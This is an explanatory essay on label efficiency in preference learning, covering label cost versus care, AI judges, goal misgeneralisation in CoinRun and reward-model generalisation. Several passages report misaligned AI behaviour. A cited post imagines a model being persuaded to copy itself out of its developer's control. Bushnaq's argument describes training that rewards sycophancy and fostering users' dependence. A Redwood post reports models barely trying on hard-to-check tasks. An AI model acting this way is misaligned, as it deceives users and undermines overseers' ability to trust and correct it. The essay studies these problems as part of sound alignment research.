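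The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right. Mallen and Belrose trained a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on 8,000 correct labels and used it to produce the unreliable ones. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the unreliable labels, followed by a separate set of correct ones. They varied the total budget and how it was split between the two kinds of label.

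Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, because 64 good ones were too few to learn from, and buying only good labels worked best with $1,024 or more. Between roughly $256 and $1,024, a mixture beat either kind alone. The model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and once more of those added little, the good ones were worth their price.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
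|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

These figures are averages over three of the tasks. With a budget of $257, a 90% share of cheap labels means about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, so a little over half the money still went on good labels. Putting two worked examples in front of each question also raised accuracy on a $65 budget from 70% to 75%.

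The results support Shlegeris's argument in one respect. Good labels are the better purchase only when the developer can afford enough of them to finish training, and that takes less money if the learner needs fewer labels. Mallen and Belrose saw signs of this when they compared models of different sizes on a broad test of knowledge. Llama-3 8B did not learn reliably from 256 or even 1,024 good labels, while training drew out most of the 70B version's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten. They call this weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini differs from the Llama models in more than size.

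These experiments still differ from training on preferences. The models answered yes-or-no questions and did not have to find good behaviour by trial and error. The cheap labels came from a small model rather than from hurried people, whose mistakes may follow other patterns. Mallen and Belrose also could not study accuracy above 99%, where a rare security hole would matter, because the tests themselves contain errors.

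*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides evidence from actual preference data, on a much larger scale. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding pairs that had passed through the project's two-stage checking process improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the work over about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Quality clearly mattered more than volume here, but the checked collection still contained hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the project was very different from collecting a thousand one-hour judgements.

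### Written feedback from an expert

Developers can also make each judgement more useful by asking the expert for more than a choice. Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert score each answer and critique it in detail in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Like Shlegeris, they were interested in work that people can judge well but can judge only a little of.

They ran the experiment in two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them. In both settings, a second copy of the weaker model served as the reward model and learned to grade as the expert would.

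Ye and Benton established a ceiling by training each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 for the research plans. They reported how much of this gain could be recovered by methods that used fewer expert grades.

In the first family of methods, the expert's feedback went into the reward model's prompt. For the stories, the best version worked like this:

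1. The expert grades a batch of fresh stories.
2. A strong model reads ten of the critiques, compares them with the reward model's own grades and writes a marking guide. It does this 20 times, and the three guides that agree best with the expert on 800 stories become the reward.
3. The policy trains on that reward for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen by more than one standard deviation, training continues. If it has, the policy has reached over-optimisation, so training stops and the process starts again with new feedback.

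The stopping rule is there because Ye and Benton found the damage from over-optimisation hard to undo. It also requires many expert grades. Each guide drew on only ten critiques, but most of the about 3,000 expert grades were used to choose between guides and check for over-optimisation.

In the second family, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's critiques. These reward models held up better, so they dropped the stopping rule and collected new feedback at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps.

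| Setting | How the reward model learned | Gain recovered | Saving in expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Given only the expert's instructions | 8% | Not applicable |
| | Marking guides in the prompt | Up to 35% | About 50-fold |
| | Fine-tuning, less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| | Fine-tuning, more feedback | 100% | 3-fold |
| Haiku 4.5, research plans | Given only the expert's instructions | 39% | Not applicable |
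| | Marking guides in the prompt | About 35% | About 30-fold |
| | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

The largest savings came with much worse results. Using a fiftieth of the labels recovered only about a third of the possible gain, and for Haiku 4.5 the marking guides did no better than the plain instructions. The fine-tuning results are more convincing, particularly on research plans, where a tenth of the labels was enough to avoid any loss.

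The most direct test of label quality used the same number of expert grades with and without the critiques. A reward model trained on the scores alone led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, whereas one trained on the full critiques recovered the whole gain. In another test, the critiques alone worked as well as the critiques and scores together. So the content of the critiques matters a great deal, and a count of labels doesn't measure it.

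Using a language model as the expert makes such an experiment affordable, but it means nobody tested whether people would write equally useful critiques or how long they would take. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The same expert model supplied the feedback and scored the final policies, and the scoring prompts were new but of the same kind, so the results give little evidence of how the learned rewards would do on other kinds of work.

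### When AI models supply the labels

An obvious objection is that labels are no longer scarce, because AI models can produce them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference at $1 to more than $10, and of AI feedback at less than a cent. In robotics, *ARM* (2026) reported that people labelling whether a robot was making progress completed 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, while an automatic system completed more than 400,000.

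If a thousand more labels cost less than ten dollars, an algorithm that avoids needing them saves little money. This objection holds against any paper that counts AI labels and presents the total as human effort saved.

It is weaker against the argument about careful judgement, because someone still has to find out whether the AI judge is right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) considers a common case, in which a developer wants to know how often a model fails and has a huge number of AI verdicts but only a few trusted human ones. The share of answers that the judge flags as failures is

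flagged = (true failure rate × hit rate) + (1 − true failure rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If the model really fails 5% of the time, the judge will flag 14% of its answers, nearly three times the true figure. The developer can correct for this only by knowing the judge's two error rates, which have to come from the trusted labels. If the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 10%, the same 14% would imply a true failure rate of about 9.5%. Collecting more AI verdicts would not show whether the true rate is 5% or 9.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for judges that compare two models, and adds that the correction may not hold equally well for both.

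Those two papers are about evaluation, but AI labels used for training have the same weakness. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but relatively free of bias, and AI preference data as the reverse. Collecting more data averages out noise but not bias, so it is hard to substitute one kind for the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects human oversight to stay expensive and recommends cheaper AI judges to extend it. It also warns that these judges will be less accurate than human oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

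Cheap AI labels therefore change which labels are worth saving. For data in which the labeller picks the best of several answers, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends offering human labellers more answers each time, so that each judgement is more informative. With an AI judge, it recommends spending the money on a larger number of simpler comparisons. The paper may understate how much work this asks of people, though. It says that finding the best of N answers takes log₂ N comparisons, or three for eight answers, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons in total.

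### What careful labels leave undecided

A commenter under Hilton's post raised a different problem, which is that training data does not determine how a system generalises. For any score a system can reach on that data, many policies would reach it, some good and some bad. Even flawless labels may not determine which one training produces. The commenter added that training may affect a system mainly by giving it a rich understanding of the world and goals of its own, which need not have any simple relation to the labels.

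Hilton replied that his post addressed only half of the problem, outer alignment, which is whether the training data favours an aligned policy over every unaligned one. He had not meant to play down the other half, robustness, which is whether the system then behaves well in new situations. Another commenter doubted that the two can be separated so cleanly, arguing that nobody can build a system that generalises poorly and add good generalisation afterwards.

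The objection does limit what careful labels can achieve. Extra care corrects labels that favour the wrong behaviour, but only more varied comparisons can rule out a wrong goal that fits every label. Suppose every labelled clip of the cheetah shows it on flat ground with a wall to the right, so that running right and running towards the wall look identical. An expert could study each pair for an hour and the labels would still fit both goals. A clip in which the goals conflict, such as one with the wall on the left, would help. The labels saved could be used for comparisons like that, if someone thought to include them, so the budget argument still holds in a modified form.

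### Where the savings go

All of this assumes that developers spend what they save on better labels. A company that needs a tenth as many labels can instead collect them just as hastily as before and cut its labelling bill by 90%, which makes the learned goal no more trustworthy.

Most papers that report label savings don't test whether the saved effort would be better spent on more careful labels. Metcalf and colleagues compare 50 labels with 500, but their simulated teacher can't take more care when it has fewer labels to give. Melikidze and colleagues need a sixth of the pairs, but the same AI judge rates them the same way. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on 500 trusted labels and uses it to label the rest of the data, which works about as well as using 1,000 to 2,500 trusted labels directly. The result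 is useful, but the paper reports it as a number of labels and does not test whether 500 better ones would do more. Even in Muslimani and Taylor's study with human participants, both methods received the same number of labels, and participants were not given extra time per clip to make use of the method's lower need for labels.

Researchers who do study the trade-off tend to start from a fixed budget. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide that budget between correct answers, which are expensive, and judgements about which of two AI answers is better. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) work out a similar split for test data, between rating more items and having more people rate each one.

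Preference-learning benchmarks could adopt the same approach with little extra work. An experimenter could price labels from B-Pref's Oracle teacher at ten times those from its Mistake teacher, give every method the same budget, and see whether the label-efficient methods do better by buying fewer, more accurate labels. A large number of labels can average out random mistakes, so the Myopic teacher would make a harder test. More of its labels would only teach the reward model to give the end of each clip too much weight.

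## The case against: a label count does not show what was learned

The cheetah with a wall to its right showed that even flawless labels can fit two goals at once. Critics of label efficiency start from that gap. Their argument has four steps:

1. Alignment matters most in situations that nobody has labelled.
2. A method can fit its labels quickly and still be wrong in those situations.
3. The scores researchers currently use do not register this kind of error.
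4. So research that succeeds by those scores need not reduce it.

The claim about where alignment matters is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about which mistakes are worst. A small worked example can prove that a method may fit its labels and still be wrong elsewhere, but only experiments can show how often that happens. Readers can check what current scores measure by reading the benchmarks. The argument supports the conclusion that label-efficient methods need not generalise well, but whether they actually generalise badly is an empirical question.

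### Where mistakes would matter most

An online post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, gives examples of decisions that ordinary chatbot training hardly covers. A user might argue persuasively that a model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Or a model might work out that it could steer the people around it towards a world they would prefer. Labels on everyday requests provide little direct information about either case.

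According to the post, unfamiliarity also comes in degrees. If a network has learned to recognise forks with three and five prongs, a four-pronged fork is new but falls between familiar examples. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from anything in training. The post treats training a chatbot and hoping it can run the world as roughly the same kind of case as the wooden fork.

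*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the aim as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that developers can trust them in situations they can't check. It also says that, when it was written, people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. That weakens the first step for now. A company whose chatbot answers billing questions probably does most of its harm on familiar prompts, where it has plenty of labels. The step is much stronger for systems that will make rare, high-stakes decisions, but nobody can yet measure how much of the total harm will come from those decisions.

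### One coin, two goals

The best-known demonstration that training can leave a goal ambiguous uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

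Those agents received the game's true reward. The same ambiguity can arise when a program has to learn the reward from preference labels, and a version with two features is small enough to work out in full. Let c be 1 if a clip shows the agent getting the coin and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the agent reaches the right-hand end. The reward model is

R = w₁ · c + w₂ · m

Suppose the intended weights are 2 for the coin and 0 for moving right. In the training levels the two features always go together, so every labelled pair compares a clip with c = 1 and m = 1 to a failed clip with c = 0 and m = 0. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts

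P(success preferred to failure) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂))]

This formula depends only on the sum of the weights. With the intended weights the sum is 2, and the judge prefers the successful clip 88% of the time. Any other weights that add up to 2 give the same prediction for every labelled pair, so they have the same loss.

If the coin is moved to the middle of a level, the agent can take the coin and stop, or run past it to the end. The difference in reward between clips of these two behaviors is w₁ − w₂, which the labels have not constrained.

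| Weights (coin, right) | Predicted chance of preferring success to failure | Predicted chance of preferring the coin clip to the running clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 (intended) | 88% | 88% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 12% |
| −3, 5 | 88% | 0.03% |

Which weights does training end up with? Both features have the same value in every labelled clip, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum moves towards 2, but the difference stays wherever it started. If both weights start at 0, they finish at 1 and 1, and the model rates the two new clips as equal. More labels make the sum more precise and leave the difference alone:

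| Labels | Typical error in w₁ + w₂ | Error in w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 2 |

One label from a reliable judge on the new pair shows which weight is larger, which a million labels of the old kind could not. If the judge picks the coin clip, w₁ must be larger than w₂. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model will pick the wrong clip 12% of the time, but a majority of five such judgements is right about 99% of the time. Measuring the difference precisely would take many more labels, but the ranking is enough for the agent to choose the coin.

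### How the error depends on the data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Let x be the difference between the features of the two items in a labelled pair, and let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over all n pairs. Σ records how much the labelled pairs vary in each direction. For a new pair whose features differ by v, their bound implies that, with high probability,

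error in the predicted reward difference ≤ K · √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v / n )

where K depends on the number of features, the range of the rewards and how much certainty one wants. The term vᵀΣ⁻¹v is small if many labelled pairs differ in the same way as the new one, and large if few do.

In the coin example, suppose a fraction f of the labelled pairs set the coin against moving right, and the rest are of the original kind. For a new pair where the features disagree, vᵀΣ⁻¹v works out at 1/f, so the error shrinks as

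√( 1 / (f · n) )

The product f · n is the number of labelled pairs in which the features disagree. If they disagree in 1% of 10,000 pairs, the full set provides only as much information about the coin-versus-right question as those 100 pairs would alone. If f is 0, Σ has no inverse and the labels place no limit on the error. Zhu and colleagues assume a maximum size for the weights, which keeps the error finite, but that limit would be the same with no data.

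They also construct a choice among four options where a policy that takes the option with the highest learned reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best option on average, however many labels it has. A more cautious policy, which marks down options that the data cover poorly, gets steadily closer to the best as labels accumulate. This gives some theoretical support to the KL penalty in RLHF, which also discourages unfamiliar answers. But such caution works only if the labels cover good behaviour, and it avoids the ambiguous cases without settling what the judge wanted in them.

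Real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features, so the formula is only a guide to them. Still, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained reward models on several real preference datasets and tested them all on the same questions. Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, produced fairly large gaps between the scores of good and bad answers but covered the test comparisons poorly. Their reward models did worse than one trained on SHP, which had better coverage. Coverage alone did not determine accuracy, since the most accurate model came from a dataset with slightly less coverage than SHP and much larger gaps.

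The video-game results also fit this argument. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59% of test levels, less than four points more than an agent that just moved and jumped rightwards at random. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved performance. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere.

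A neural network may still need much more than one informative example. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in the region. Any variation is eventually enough for a linear model, but a network can apparently keep relying on a simple cue that is usually right despite a fair amount of contrary evidence.

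### What the scores miss

Every reward in the coin table would get a perfect score on B-Pref's main metric. Even with weights of −3 and 5, which penalise getting the coin, the best policy on the training levels runs to the right-hand end and collects the coin there anyway, so its true return would match that of a policy trained on the real reward. Researchers who compare reward functions directly similarly criticise judging a reward by the policy it produces.

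The third step therefore holds for most of the robotics papers, which score policies in the environment where they trained. It is less true of language models. Melikidze and colleagues tested on benchmark questions from outside their training prompts, and many teams check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. But held-back comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share its gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can be highly accurate on them and still fail systematically on some kinds of prompt or for a minority of raters. A reward model could be wrong on every prompt in a group that makes up 5% of the test and still score 95%.

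Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much such tests can miss. In their setup, a small model learns from a dataset's preference labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model. They trained on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested on others in the same category without further training. On new pairs from the training dataset, the larger model came within about 1 percentage point, on average, of a ceiling set by models trained on the original labels, but on the other datasets it fell 6.4 points short.

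The small model's mistakes account for only 1.15 points of that shortfall. The other 5.2 points remained when the larger model learned from the home dataset's original labels. This is good evidence that a reward model can look nearly perfect on its home dataset and lose accuracy on others. The meaning of the lost accuracy is less clear, because the datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles, labelling instructions and criteria for a better answer. Some of the "errors" may be disagreements between two groups of labellers.

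The same experiments help show whether choosing methods by their home score picks the ones that transfer. One comparison covers three methods, all using Llama models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost relative to the small model that supplied its labels.

| Method | HelpSteer3 (home) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
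| Ordinary training | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Training that encourages confident predictions | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| ANCHOR | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

A researcher choosing between the first two methods by their home scores would pick the one that transfers worse. But ANCHOR, the method that Le and colleagues propose, did best in all three columns. Home scores are evidently of some use in predicting transfer, though they are sometimes misleading.

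*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner demonstration that the number of labels does not determine what a model learns. It compares an ordinary reward model with the implicit reward that DPO uses. Both started from the same language models and trained with the same loss on the same data, so the number of labels was identical. The implicit reward relied more on the exact wording of answers, and it was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated them. But on mathematics and code, which neither had trained on, the implicit reward did as well as the ordinary reward model or better.

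None of these experiments varied the number of labels and measured the effect on accuracy elsewhere. They support the claim that high label efficiency does not guarantee better generalisation, but they do not show that pursuing efficiency makes generalisation worse.

### The case for well-chosen labels

A defender of label efficiency can argue from the coin example that if one label on the right pair is worth more than a million on the wrong ones, researchers should choose pairs carefully, which is what active selection does. Zhu and colleagues note that a learner exploring efficiently would query the pair with the largest vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the term that appears in the error formula. Zhao and Jun's rule, which selects pairs whose estimated difference is small and has a wide margin of error, would also immediately choose the pair that sets the coin against moving right.

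This is a good reply to the claim that work on choosing labels is a waste of time, but it has three limits. First, a learner can get labels only for clips it has. In the original CoinRun levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so somebody has to think of moving it before any clip can show it elsewhere. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests doing the equivalent for language models, by generating varied scenarios around high-stakes decisions and training on a small proportion of them.

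The learner also has to detect its own uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues asked about pairs on which several reward models disagreed. In the coin example, this works if the models start with different weights, because each model keeps its initial difference between the weight for the coin and the weight for moving right. If both weights start at 0 in every model, all the models rate the two clips as equal, and the program finds no disagreement. Neural networks do start from different random settings, but they may still tend to learn the same shortcut. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents failed in the same way from several random starts. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training favoured colour over shape.

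Finally, the reply supports active selection but not the usual way of scoring it. Suppose a method finds the crucial pair and queries it. On the training levels, the corrected reward leads to the same behaviour as the old one, so the method's return doesn't improve, but its label count goes up by one. A benchmark that counts labels and scores policies in the training setting will therefore rank it slightly below a rival that never queried the pair.

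### When the labels reward the wrong thing

The problems described so far come from missing data. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire and published in August 2026. Bushnaq argues that the main obstacle is that training systematically rewards something other than what the trainers have in mind, often without their noticing, rather than that models overfit and misunderstand what the trainers want. On this view, no amount of extra data of the same kind will fix the problem.

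Flawed training damages skills too, but Bushnaq thinks they tend to recover. Suppose a model learns from a quirk in its training data that logarithm problems nearly always have answers beginning with 2. Later it uses that shortcut while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm. The simulation performs badly, or the number contradicts another result, so the model traces the problem to the logarithm and recalculates it, whether or not a trainer is watching.

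The essay's contrasting example is sycophancy. Suppose developers collect data to teach a model to be nice, but flattering the rater sometimes gets a slightly better score. The model may end up with a mixed goal, such as doing things that seem nice while also making people psychologically dependent on it. If it later detects this tendency in its own behaviour, there is no equivalent of the failing bridge, because any change it makes will be guided by its existing goals, which include the flaw.

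A small change to the coin example shows why this is a different problem. Suppose a reward model scores answers on helpfulness and flattery. The intended weight on flattery is 0, but raters choose as if it were 0.5. If the labelled answers vary in both features independently, the error formula gives a small value in every direction, so active selection has no gap to fill. More labels bring the learned weight closer to 0.5, and an efficient method needs fewer of them to get there. A test on unfamiliar prompts would also miss the problem if the same raters supplied the reference answers. Bushnaq's argument therefore also counts against any measure of off-distribution accuracy that uses the training raters' judgments as its reference.

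Giving experts more time per label is a partial answer, since they might then see through the flattery. Bushnaq doubts this would be enough, because trainers may not recognise well-aligned behaviour when they see it. For example, a truly aligned model probably wouldn't tell graders everything they wanted to hear, and could lose marks for that.

The essay offers reasoning and examples rather than experiments. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, and suggests that training environments which reward apparent success could produce the same habit in ordinary work. These are one user's impressions, but they are what we would expect if Bushnaq's argument is right. The results of Le and colleagues point more towards missing data, because most of the lost accuracy remained even with the original labels.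 But those labels could also contain systematic errors, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

### Do values generalise further than skills?

Bushnaq's essay is part of an older debate about whether a system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. *A central AI alignment problem* argued that they would, by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things. Critics have attacked that analogy, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both sides and concludes that the analogy is not a great one.

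Others have argued since at least 2024 that the claim is backwards and values generalise further than capabilities. They point out that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about human values before anyone collects a preference label, and a reward model can be as simple as one extra layer on top of the trained model. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, but a system that is unsure how to act has no similar default.

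If this is right, missing labels are much less of a worry. In the coin example, training does not change the difference between the two weights. A model pretrained on thousands of descriptions of video games might start with a weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on moving right. Training on the original pairs would take these to 1.5 and 0.5, and the model would score the coin clip higher even though no label covered that choice. A few labels would then be enough to direct a model toward values it already represents, and counting them would be a sensible measure of progress. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good the starting point is.

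There is some evidence that the starting point helps. ANCHOR penalises a reward model for drifting too far from the internal representations it had before it saw any preference labels. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. One would expect this if pre-trained models already contain broadly useful knowledge about preferences and narrow training can damage it. The improvement is modest, though, and one of the Qwen models trained this way did worse on Anthropic Helpful than its much smaller teacher model.

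Razin and colleagues tested whether a model must be able to produce good answers before its implicit reward can judge them. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model could not produce any valid routes itself. So a model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. But this task was precisely defined and the test problems were like those in training. The same paper found that implicit rewards often misjudge paraphrased answers.

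The optimistic argument also has a gap, which its supporters partly concede. A reward model can judge ordinary situations well and still have weak spots, and a powerful policy that trains against it without restraint may find them. Understanding human values also doesn't guarantee acting on them. Bushnaq accepts that the simplest model that fits the data will contain a good description of the world, including people. The dispute is over whether training connects that knowledge to what the system does. In the sycophancy example, a model could understand niceness perfectly well and still have learned to pursue a different goal.

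## Two views that reject the choice

Some people reject the choice between label efficiency and off-distribution accuracy that the two cases so far assume. One argument is that these targets are the same property, so progress on either is progress on both. Another is that a reward only has to be accurate on behaviour the policy actually produces, so accuracy across all possible behaviour is the wrong goal, however many labels it takes.

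### The argument that the two targets are one

Participants in online discussions of alignment have argued that sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs, is the same thing as robustness off-distribution. Label efficiency is sample efficiency measured in preference labels. Any dataset has gaps between its examples, and a learner that needs fewer examples must be filling wider gaps correctly. It should therefore also generalize further beyond the data before it goes wrong. On this view, alignment ultimately requires unlimited extrapolation, which amounts to unlimited sample efficiency. One proponent gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, without any outside examples, but concedes that the analogy is incomplete because AlphaZero doesn't have to stay faithful to anyone's wishes.

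A toy model shows both the appeal of this idea and a weakness. Suppose behaviours lie along a line of length D, and each label teaches the learner the right reward for everything within a distance r. The learner needs D / 2r labels to cover the line, and a label at the end also teaches it the right reward for behaviours up to r beyond the line. If r doubles, the learner needs half as many labels and reaches twice as far past the end.

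But behaviour usually varies in many ways at once. With d independent features, the number of labels becomes

labels needed = (D / 2r)^d

so a learner that needs a tenth as many labels has a reach only 10^(1/d) times as long. With one feature that is a tenfold gain. The simulated cheetah's sensors report 17 numbers, and with 17 features the gain is about 15%. Real networks find patterns that link the features, so they should do better than this. Still, even where the two properties go together, a large saving in labels may extend the learner's reach only slightly.

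The argument also depends on two conditions. The labels must distinguish between the candidate rewards, which was impossible when the coin was always at the right-hand end. Efficiency must also be measured in the situations that matter, since a learner can master one setting with very few labels by relying on something that is true only there.

Bushnaq's essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, rejects the argument at a more basic level. Bushnaq accepts that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns and that this helps their skills carry over to new situations. But nearly any training teaches some skill. A model trained by mistake on Spanish Wikipedia, instead of the weather data it was meant to memorise, would still gain knowledge. Only supervision that accurately reflects human values pushes a model towards those values. If the labels are flawed, as in the flattery example,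 a more efficient learner reaches the wrong goal sooner.

If pre-trained models already represent human values, as the optimists about generalisation argue, a learner might need few labels because it has the right concept, in which case it would probably also be robust. But it might also need few labels because it has found a shortcut, and the number of labels alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A test on reading tasks

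Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, directly tested the link between sample efficiency and robustness, though not on preferences. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions about a passage. They used 14 datasets, training on some and testing on others.

Liu and colleagues called a model more sample-efficient if it needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy on new items from the dataset it was trained on (its home accuracy). They called it more robust if it did better on other datasets than a model with the same home accuracy. Two models rarely have exactly the same home accuracy, so they trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results.

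| Change to the model | Effect on sample efficiency | Effect on average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the task as a natural-language prompt | Better, but only with few examples | Better, but only with few examples |
| Using a larger model | Better on all three tasks | Better on reviews only |
| Pre-training on more text | Better on all three tasks | Better on reviews and sentence pairs, not on passages |

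Prompts had essentially stopped helping by about 1,000 examples for sentence pairs and 130 for reviews. Averages also hid large differences between datasets. For instance, larger models trained on single-sentence film reviews became more accurate on other single sentences but no better at judging reviews several paragraphs long.

Among models with the same accuracy on the original dataset, those with no training on the task did no better on other datasets than those trained on a few prompted examples, and sometimes did worse. This is evidence against the idea that labels do harm by teaching shortcuts, because if they did, the models that had seen no labels should have been the most robust.

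These results are fairly strong evidence against a general identity, but they come from BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards, and from tasks with definite right answers. Liu and colleagues also set a stricter test than a developer may need, because they counted only the robustness a model had beyond what its home accuracy would predict. Suppose every model scores 15 points lower on a shifted test set than at home. If one model needs 1,000 labels to reach 90% at home and another needs 4,000, each needs that same number to reach 75% on the shifted set. By the study's definition, the two models are equally robust, but the first needs a quarter as many labels in both settings.

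Some theory supports this more modest kind of carry-over. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) studies a simple kind of model when the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. It derives a linear relationship between error on familiar data and error on shifted data. The slope is never negative, so reducing error on familiar data doesn't increase error on shifted data. The relative benefit is larger when the shifted data are harder. Real models can depart from such a line, as Liu's longer film reviews show.

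### Counting labels on a shifted test set

If the two targets really are one, a benchmark can measure both with a single number:

N(α) = the fewest labels at which accuracy on a shifted test set reaches α

This is still a measure of label efficiency, but a method gets no credit for a shortcut that works only in the training setting.

In this invented example, two methods each train a reward model on preference labels for everyday questions, and lawyers supply the reference labels for a test set of legal questions. Method A's model quickly learns that people usually prefer the more confident answer. Method B collects labels on a wide range of questions, and its model learns more slowly. The figures are the percentage of pairs each reward model ranks correctly.

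| Labels | A, everyday questions | B, everyday questions | A, legal questions | B, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84 | 72 | 66 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 80 | 69 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 86 | 71 | 75 |
| 4,000 | 95 | 90 | 73 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 96 | 92 | 74 | 83 |
| 16,000 | 97 | 93 | 75 | 85 |

A paper that set a target of 90% on everyday questions would correctly report that A needs 1,000 labels and B needs 4,000, a fourfold saving for A. With a target of 75% on legal questions, it would report, also correctly, that B needs 2,000 labels and A needs 16,000, an eightfold saving for B.

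The result also depends on the target. If 65% on legal questions were enough, A would win again, with 500 labels to B's 1,000. A never reaches 80%, so it has no label count to report for that target. Researchers would therefore need to fix the targets before running the experiment, or publish the whole curve. They should also report each test set separately, since an average could hide a failure like the one on long film reviews.

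The labels discussed so far all come from the training setting. A commenter in a discussion of Google's Gemini 1.5 called for experiments on how many labels RLHF needs when it moves to a new domain. The model could read more than a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and paying people to read many different texts of that length from scratch would be very expensive. The commenter thought that after plenty of RLHF on short texts, a few thousand labels on long ones might be enough. If 1,000 were enough, a budget of $2 million would allow $2,000 per label, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time.

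The same commenter was even more interested in combining hundreds of thousands of rough labels with about 1,000 very careful ones. One part of the reward model would learn from the rough labels, and another would learn to predict how the careful labels differ from them. If 100 skilled employees each spent five days per label, they would finish the careful set in 50 days.

A benchmark could report these two counts separately, as labels from the old domain and labels from the new one. The second count would indicate how much the old labels had already determined about the reward. If the old labels leave only two plausible rewards, a few new comparisons can decide between them, as in the coin example. If they taught the model something irrelevant or wrong, the model may need almost as many new labels as if it had started from scratch.

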